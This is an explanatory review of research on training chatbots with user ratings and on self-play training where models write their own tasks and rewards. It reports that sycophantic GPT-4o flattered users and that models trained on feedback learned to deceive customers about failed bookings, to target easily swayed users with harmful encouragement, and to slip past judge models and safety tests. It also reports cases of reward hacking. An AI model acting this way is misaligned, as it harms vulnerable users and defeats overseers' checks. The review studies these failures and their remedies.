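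Irvine and colleagues then ran live experiments in which only some users got this selection. The gain in conversation length grew steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. It reached 50% with 24 million labelled replies, though some of that came from showing the network more of the conversation. The best version lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The researchers also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days, and those with the improved bot were over 30% more likely to keep coming back.

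This was far stronger evidence about real people than a judge model's score, and the labels cost almost nothing, but they measured only whether people kept talking. That may be close to the purpose of entertainment, but it can be the opposite of what an assistant is for. If someone asks for a phone number, gets it and leaves, the reply is labeled a failure. Counting return visits avoids this mistake, since a satisfied user may come back with another question, but people also return to things that don't benefit them.

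### Learning from what users write next

A user who sends a follow-up message gives more information than one who leaves. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort user messages from the WildChat collection.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another try, with feedback | 26.5% |
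| Another try, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Users corrected the chatbot about twenty times as often as they praised it. After the fifth turn, more than four fifths of their messages were further attempts that included feedback. A system that collected only thumbs and star ratings would miss most of this feedback. A complaint such as "add some statistics" also specifies what the model should change.

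Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, turned these messages into training pairs. When a user complained, the model rewrote its earlier reply to address the complaint, and DPO trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. For requests without feedback, a model used the user's past conversations to write a short description of what they liked. The chatbot then wrote 64 replies, a reward model scored them using this description, and the best and worst became a training pair.

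When people prefer different answers, the equilibrium policy of Munos and colleagues mixes answers at random, while this model estimates what the current user prefers. Such differences are common. Among 5,000 users, 60% wanted expert-level replies and 24% wanted replies that a beginner could follow.

Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and beat strong alternatives at personalisation and at following instructions, and a study with human raters gave the same result. The method based on descriptions of users won 77.9% of comparisons on the length-corrected test also used for SPPO. Rewriting also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but in that experiment the researchers simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong.

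Real users had less control over the result than the paper's title suggests. The people in WildChat had been talking to ChatGPT, and Jin and colleagues replaced its replies with new ones from Llama, so the users' complaints were originally about ChatGPT's replies. Jin and colleagues also used a reward model to discard any rewrite that scored below the original. That filter was essential because real feedback is noisy and sometimes harmful, but it meant that the final decision about which rewrites to keep depended on a model's scores.

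### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model very sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI described this as an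 early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small live experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on a release, and it released the update because of the good test results and user feedback. A live experiment that counts users' approval can't reveal that a model has learned to seek approval too eagerly, because this fault raises the count.

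### Finding the users who can be swayed

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see how far this could go (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They simulated the users for ethical reasons and because of the cost. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 talked to the simulated users, who rated its replies, and the researchers used KTO to train it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly every setting.

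| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good first experience with it | To leave out the risks |
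| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the ratings were misleading because the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. A real customer wouldn't be able to see this either until they reached the airport.

In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues made only some of the users easy to sway, because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone rewards bad advice. Even when just 2% of users were easy to sway, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sound advice.

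A simplified case shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose 2% of users approve only when the chatbot encourages them, and the other 98% approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that advises everyone well gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. To reach 100%, the chatbot has to tell the two groups apart and encourage only the 2%. The company would then see approval rise by two percentage points, even though the chatbot is harming the minority.

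The simulated users' backgrounds hinted at whether they were gullible or independent, which made the model's task easier, but the targeting also appeared without these hints. Larger models in Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behaviour too. The evidence on how often real people give such ratings is weaker, and the conversations were only one or two turns long. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce a clear increase in harm. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation over long conversations to become more effective as training methods improve.

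### Remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's results on public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

A judge model that removed harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but its results varied. The variants were a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid, and none was clearly best. In the booking task, the judge stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This is harder for a judge to flag and for a customer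 to notice. In other settings, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had let through.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before replying, the reasoning almost never led it to withhold the harmful advice, and usually justified the advice as being for the user's own good.

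OpenAI's remedies were mostly changes to how it approves a release. It said it would block launches over behaviour problems, such as sycophancy or deception, even when its metrics were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to people who try the model by hand, and let some users opt in to an earlier trial. The announcement included no measurements of how well these changes would work. The episode strongly supports giving testers more weight, since they were the ones who had noticed that something was off.

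Sycophancy tests are less reliable when a model behaves badly with only a few people. Williams and colleagues found that training on users' ratings often didn't change a model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, even when every user was easy to sway. When only 2% of users were easy to sway, the scores were the same as before training. A judge model could recognise the more blatant cases, but only if it read conversations with the kind of users the trained model had learned to target, and outside evaluators don't normally have access to those conversations.

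Another option is to withhold information about the rater from the model. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users because the model usually has no information about them and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But withholding this information would also rule out the personalisation that Jin and colleagues achieved. A chatbot can learn from a description of someone that they like plain explanations, but also that they are lonely or easily led. Jin and colleagues evaluated personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, which would not show whether a model had begun to exploit such information.

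Collecting ratings later would remove some of the incentive to deceive. If the booking service asked its customers for a rating after the flight, a false confirmation would get the worst score. Silver and Sutton favour this kind of label. Later ratings would help least with conversations about personal problems, where a user who has come to depend on the chatbot's encouragement may still be grateful for it months later.

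## Models that set their own tasks

Someone has to supply the questions, whether people or models judge the answers. Go needs only an empty board, but most of the methods so far relied on users' messages, exam problems or scenarios that researchers had written or collected. Since 2025, several groups have tried having the model write the questions too. The model writes requests in one role, usually called the challenger, and answers them in another, the solver. The solver earns more for better answers and the challenger for requests that the solver finds difficult, so the requests should get harder as the answers improve. This would give a language model starting situations and rising difficulty, as Go does, but the method would still need a way to judge the answers.

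### Code and mathematics

Training models on tasks they set themselves worked first where answers are easy to check. In Absolute Zero (2025), a model invents programming tasks and a program checks the answers by running the code. R-Zero (2025) has no checker, so the solver attempts each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. If seven of ten attempts at a sum give 12, those seven earn the reward even if 12 is wrong.

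The solver learns nothing from a question it gets right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, so R-Zero keeps questions that it gets right on some attempts but not all. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes other methods with the same aim, which reward the challenger when the solver's success rate is middling or when its answers vary by a certain amount.

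Neither code execution nor majority voting can score responses to open-ended requests. A program can't check whether a condolence letter is correct, and ten attempts at writing one produce ten different letters, so there is no majority answer.

### A model that grades its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had already tried the simplest alternative, letting the model grade itself. The model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them. DPO then trains it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the improved model writes and grades the next batch. The prompts are generated from a seed set, so the method still starts from collected data.

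Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, accept that this can work but warn that it may reinforce the judge's biases. If a model slightly overrates answers with bullet points, its highest-scoring answer to each prompt will tend to have more of them than its lowest-scoring one, so the next version will write more bullet points. That version also does the grading, and nothing in this process corrects the bias.

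Later methods still had the model supply much of its own training signal, but most added something to stop this kind of drift.

### Hard prompts and Language Self-Play

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta had a single Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters play both challenger and solver. A special prompt makes it act as the challenger. The solver writes several answers to each of the challenger's requests, and a separate preference model scores them. Each answer's credit is its score minus the average score for that request. The challenger's credit is the average score over all requests minus the average for its own request, so it gets more credit when the solver does badly. The table shows this calculation for two requests with invented scores.

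| Request | Scores of three answers | Average | Solver's credits | Challenger's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two kinds of school | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | −1, 0, +1 | −1 |
| Design a submarine | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | −2, 0, +2 | +1 |

Training also applies the usual penalty to both roles for straying from the starting model. Here the penalty has the added purpose of discouraging the challenger from writing gibberish to lower the solver's scores.

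The requests got harder as training went on. After 500 steps, one request was for a comparison of how Montessori and traditional classrooms approach student-led projects. After 1,000, another was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. By 1,500, the challenger was requesting a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The later requests are hard mainly because they are close to impossible, which easily brings down the average. The solver warned that the submarine might not be feasible, then produced a design anyway. It wrote that the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level. The correct figure is about 11 times, and nothing in the training loop checks for such errors.

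In some runs the game degenerated into nonsense. With an earlier preference model, for example, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score. A frozen copy of the starting model awards one point for each of seven criteria met, such as whether the request is clear and whether the answer covers its core. If V is the preference model's average score and Q is the average quality score, the solver gets V + Q and the challenger gets Q − V. These add up to 2Q, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and a challenger that writes a muddled request loses points even if the solver fails. With the quality score, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

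The researchers compared the result with ordinary GRPO training on Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions that an earlier OpenAI model had generated from a small set of human-written examples. Both methods used the same preference model. GPT-4o then judged each trained model against the original one on AlpacaEval, a test of 805 single requests. The model trained on Alpaca's prompts won 40.9% of comparisons, self-play with the quality score won 40.6%, and self-play without it won 40.1%. These figures are improvements even though they are below 50%, because comparisons can end in ties, and the researchers put the original model's win rate against itself at one third. The 0.3-point gap between training on Alpaca and self-play with the quality score is only two or three requests, so the two methods did about equally well.

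Self-play also helped a little when applied to the model already trained on Alpaca. It raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1% with the quality score, but lowered it to 40.0% without the score. Most of the improvement came on Vicuna, a part of the test with only 80 conversational, open-ended questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. On Koala, a set closer to what chatbot users type, the model got worse, probably because the challenger's requests were more orderly than those of real users. Simulated customers had a similar fault, since they gave all their details at once.

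"Data-free" in the paper's title refers to the prompts. The preference model that scored every answer was trained on comparisons that people and AI systems had curated together, and Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that its scoring limits how good the solver can become. They had dropped the earlier preference model because higher scores from it did not lead to better results on AlpacaEval, so their choice of preference model depended partly on that test.

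### Tasks drawn from documents

A request for an impossible submarine earns the challenger a high reward in Language Self-Play. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, avoid this by rewarding requests of medium difficulty and by tying each one to a document. The model plays three roles:

1. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task that should take some research, such as a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing.
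2. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the same material and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.
3. The solver sees the task but not the article or the rubric. It searches for what it needs and writes an answer.
4. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the answer's score is the share that it met.

The solver learns from this score by GRPO. The challenger's reward for difficulty depends on the solver's average score g over several attempts:

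difficulty reward = 1 − |g − 0.5| / 0.5.

The challenger earns a reward of 1 if the solver meets half of the criteria on average. It earns 0.4 if the solver meets 80% of them, and nothing if the solver meets none or all of them, as happens when a task is impossible or trivial.

The judge is no more capable than the solver was at the start, but it has read something the solver hasn't. The score therefore depends partly on a fact hidden from one of the players, as with the werewolves' identities or the diagnoses in AMIE's simulated consultations. How well this works depends on the rubric. When Kwan and colleagues had a smaller model with 4 billion parameters write the rubrics, the solver's average fell by 2.8 points. The smaller model often left out the facts in the document, so any answer on the right subject could pass. Changing the size of the model that marked the answers made a difference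 of only 0.7 points. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports a test of 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. Every model tested was harder to mislead when it had a rubric.

A task counts only if the judge finds that it refers to things the solver can identify by searching and that it is about the document. Kwan and colleagues call these two checks quality gates. Without them, the challenger wrote generic tasks that had nothing to do with the document but still produced middling scores. The solver exploited the judge's tendency to give long answers higher marks, so the solver's score shrinks once an answer passes a certain length.

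Both precautions were necessary. Three rounds of training raised Qwen3 8B's average score on eight tests from 37.7 to 43.1. Without the gates the average ended at 37.4, and without the length penalty it ended at 32.8, both below the starting score. These versions kept pace with the full method for the first two rounds, so a shorter experiment would have missed the problem.

For comparison, Kwan and colleagues trained each model on about 9,000 collected prompts with rubrics from stronger models. The table shows the average over the eight tests. The last column shows the result on WildBench, which is the closest of the eight to ordinary chatbot use.

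| Starting model | Before | Collected prompts | SCOPE | WildBench, before and after SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 33.8, 35.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 45.7, 46.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 35.5, 40.9 |

The model's own tasks were about as useful as the collected ones. An OpenAI model, not the training judge, graded these tests, so the solver can't have done well merely by learning the training judge's quirks. The gains were largest on research questions, averaging 11.1 points, and much smaller on tests of helping users, averaging 3.0. Part of the improvement came from using the search tool in the required format, which all three models learned in the first round. That round accounts for 6.5 of Qwen2.5's 10.4-point gain.

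The solver's gains also depended on the challenger continuing to learn. When the researchers stopped training the challenger after the first round, the Qwen3 solver's average rose by only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when both roles kept learning. By then, the solver was scoring 0.71 on tasks meant to produce a score of 0.5. This is the clearest evidence that tasks a model sets for itself can keep getting harder as it improves, as the game does in Go when a model plays a copy of itself. Even so, the gains shrank from 2.0 points in the first round to 0.4 in the sixth.

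### Hints instead of a judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge altogether. Their challenger, called the Proposer, writes a request and a short hint on how to answer it well. For a resignation email, for example, the hint might be to give thanks for specific experiences and keep the reason for leaving brief. The solver, called the Generator, answers the request without seeing the hint. The program then measures how much less likely that same answer would have been if the Generator had seen the hint:

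δ = (1/T) · Σ [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request and hint)].

The sum runs over the T tokens of the answer, and each token's probability is also conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose the answer has three tokens, and the hint lowers their log-probabilities by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. Then δ = 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37. The hint makes the whole answer about a third as likely, since e^−1.1 is about 0.33. Dividing by T prevents the Proposer from increasing its reward just by eliciting longer answers.

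A small δ can mean that the request was easy and the Generator would have followed the advice anyway, or that the hint was useless. A large δ should mean that the request was hard and the hint supplied something missing. The Proposer's reward is therefore δ, minus 0.03 for every 100 characters of hint beyond the first 200, and minus a penalty for repeating the same kind of question. The Generator then answers each request twice, once with the hint and once without. DPO trains it to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint when given only the request, so that it learns to write that way without the hint.

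### Is a shift an improvement?

The signal measures how much a hint changes the response, but not whether the change is good. If someone asks for a birthday message to a colleague and the hint is "write it in Latin", every word of the original English message becomes much less likely. The hint is short and the request may be unique, so neither penalty applies, and the Proposer earns a high reward for bad advice. A false hint about a date or a dosage could also earn a high reward. The Proposer's hints are linked to quality by its instructions, which ask for helpful hints, and by what it has learned from human writing about helpful advice. Its reward does nothing to preserve this link, and G-Zero trains the Proposer without the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.

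Huang and colleagues suspect that large shifts often come from hints that give away the answer, so they train the Generator only on the half of the pairs with the smallest δ, even though the Proposer is rewarded for large shifts. In the pairs that remained in the first round with Qwen, δ averaged about 0.05, so the hint made a typical token about 5% less likely. The researchers also prove that the method approaches the best possible policy in a simplified setting, but the guarantee includes an error term for pairs in which the hinted answer was worse, and the proof assumes that this term is small.

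Chu and colleagues measured how often such automatic labels are right. In J-Zero, the judge learns from pairs in which one answer ought to be better because of how the model produced it. In one kind of pair, the model produces the preferred answer by splitting the task into parts, solving each one and combining the results, and the rejected answer in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round. This rose to more than half from the fourth round and later to 70 to 80%. These labels can therefore be mostly wrong until the model is good enough to benefit from splitting up the task.

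The main evidence for G-Zero is the trained Generator's performance. The table gives the Generator's AlpacaEval score, corrected for length, and its average over seven scores. The table also includes R-Zero, which is trained only on questions with a definite answer.

| Starting model | Training | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | None | 8.94 | 33.95 |
| | R-Zero | 8.04 | 32.59 |
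| | G-Zero, two rounds | 8.47 | 35.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | None | 24.12 | 42.77 |
| | R-Zero | 21.74 | 40.89 |
| | G-Zero, two rounds | 27.86 | 43.90 |

The average score rose for both Qwen and Llama, but it is a poor measure of conversation because only one of the seven scores it combines tests chat. Four others score the same instruction-following test in different ways, and two come from mathematics competitions. With Qwen, about half of the gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where the score rose from 7.19 to 12.40, while the chat score fell slightly. With Llama, chat accounted for nearly half of the gain, but the chat score rose only in the second round, after a small drop in the first, so a replication would be useful.

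The method was designed for open-ended requests, yet it improved Qwen at mathematics and the other model at chat. More than 70% of the training pairs in Qwen's first round were about advice, writing and other tasks without a checkable answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to structure its answers and that this carried over to mathematics. This is plausible for a base model, since SPIRAL's games also helped base models much more than models with further training.

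R-Zero lowered the chat scores of both models, which suggests that practice on questions with definite answers can make a model worse at conversation. But when Chu and colleagues reran both methods on the same Qwen model, R-Zero raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.93 to 18.37, and G-Zero raised it to 18.39. The two papers must have set up the test differently, because they report different scores for the untrained model. Chu and colleagues also reported each method at its best point, before its scores began to fall. Until someone reconciles these results, R-Zero's losses on chat are weak evidence that this kind of practice generally harms conversation.

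### Training the judge as well

J-Zero scored 33.53 in that comparison, far above the others. It trains all three of its models, a challenger, a solver and a judge. Chu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge eventually becomes useless, because once the solver meets all the judge's criteria, the scores no longer separate good answers from better ones. The split-and-combine pairs are meant to show the judge answers slightly better than the solver can write in one attempt. In other pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, since only the solver is trained to answer. Claude preferred the solver's answer in 87.9% of these pairs at first and in about 66% later, as the tasks became too hard for both.

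J-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three open-ended tests from 9.58 to 20.81 over ten rounds. With the judge frozen, the average levelled off at 16.37. Training the judge clearly helped, but about 60% of the gain came without it. The frozen judge was an off-the-shelf preference model from the same series that Kuba and colleagues used. R-Zero and G-Zero, which have no such judge, reached only 12.66 and 10.89. Much of J-Zero's advantage may therefore come from the human preferences already in its judge, although the paper's title describes the method as self-evolution "from Zero Data".

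### Sixty runs with a self-chosen reward

A model trained without an outside judge, a document or a rule can end up behaving in almost any way. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, most of them about AI risk, moral dilemmas or the model itself. After each answer, the model had to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. GRPO then used that number as the reward for the answer. The choice of number was rewarded only for being valid, so training did not directly teach the model to give itself high rewards.

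Zhong ran this 60 times. In half of the runs, the follow-up question asked only what reward the answer deserved. In the other half, the question told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. Within each half, the runs began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order.

All 60 trained models turned out somewhat different. Some claimed humanlike feelings, one spoke like a Party loyalist, and others professed love for the universe or wrote strings of hyphenated words. One praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10", a direct form of reward hacking. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but trained versions called themselves anything from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many also said they were conscious, which the original had always denied. This is weak evidence about their inner life, since many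 of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question.

The cause is probably the same as when two copies of a model settle on a private meaning for "table the budget". When the model has no firm standard, small accidents decide which answers score best, and training makes those answers more likely. Because the same network also grades the answers, a change in how it answers can change what it rewards, and the next round may push it further in the same direction. Each run can become consistent with itself without becoming better, and Zhong found that most runs did become consistent.

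As Zhong says, this was a toy project, with a 2-billion-parameter model and few checks on which design choices mattered. Questions about a model's own nature also leave more room to drift than a request to fix a spreadsheet. But the project isolates what happens when the score depends only on the model being trained.

### What anchors the score

The methods differ most in how much of the score the solver cannot influence. The table omits the general text used to pretrain all of these models.

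| Method | Source of the score | What stays fixed | Human material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | Preference model and a copy of the starting model | Both | Comparisons behind the preference model |
| SCOPE | Copy of the starting model, with a document | Judge and document | Wikipedia |
| G-Zero | The current model's own predictions | Nothing outside the model | Example requests and hints |
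| J-Zero | A judge that keeps learning | The rule for which answer counts as better | Comparisons behind the first judge |
| Self-chosen reward | The current model's own rating | Nothing | Prompts and earlier chat training |

Even G-Zero's loop contains more human guidance than "zero data" suggests. The researchers wrote the Proposer's instructions, which list the kinds of task to draw from, limit mathematical requests to about one in six, and give two complete examples of a good request and hint. The list reflects a judgement about what users want, and it helps explain why advice and writing dominated the training pairs.

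Instruction tuning is another hidden source of human feedback. Kuba and colleagues, Kwan and colleagues, and, in their Llama experiment, Huang and colleagues all started with models that developers had already trained to be helpful. When a frozen copy of such a model writes a rubric or awards points for clarity, it applies standards that came from people's examples and ratings, so those ratings still shape the score even though no one has to provide new ones.

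Even a reliable anchor can also cover only part of what matters. SCOPE's documents can be used to catch a wrong date in an answer, but they are little help in judging whether advice suits the person who asked. Preference models cover tone and helpfulness better but are easier to fool, a weakness exploited by the solver that answered everything in Python. Most of these experiments also stop at a single reply. SCOPE's solver works over several turns, but it uses them to query a search engine, and the challenger never follows up to correct a misunderstanding.
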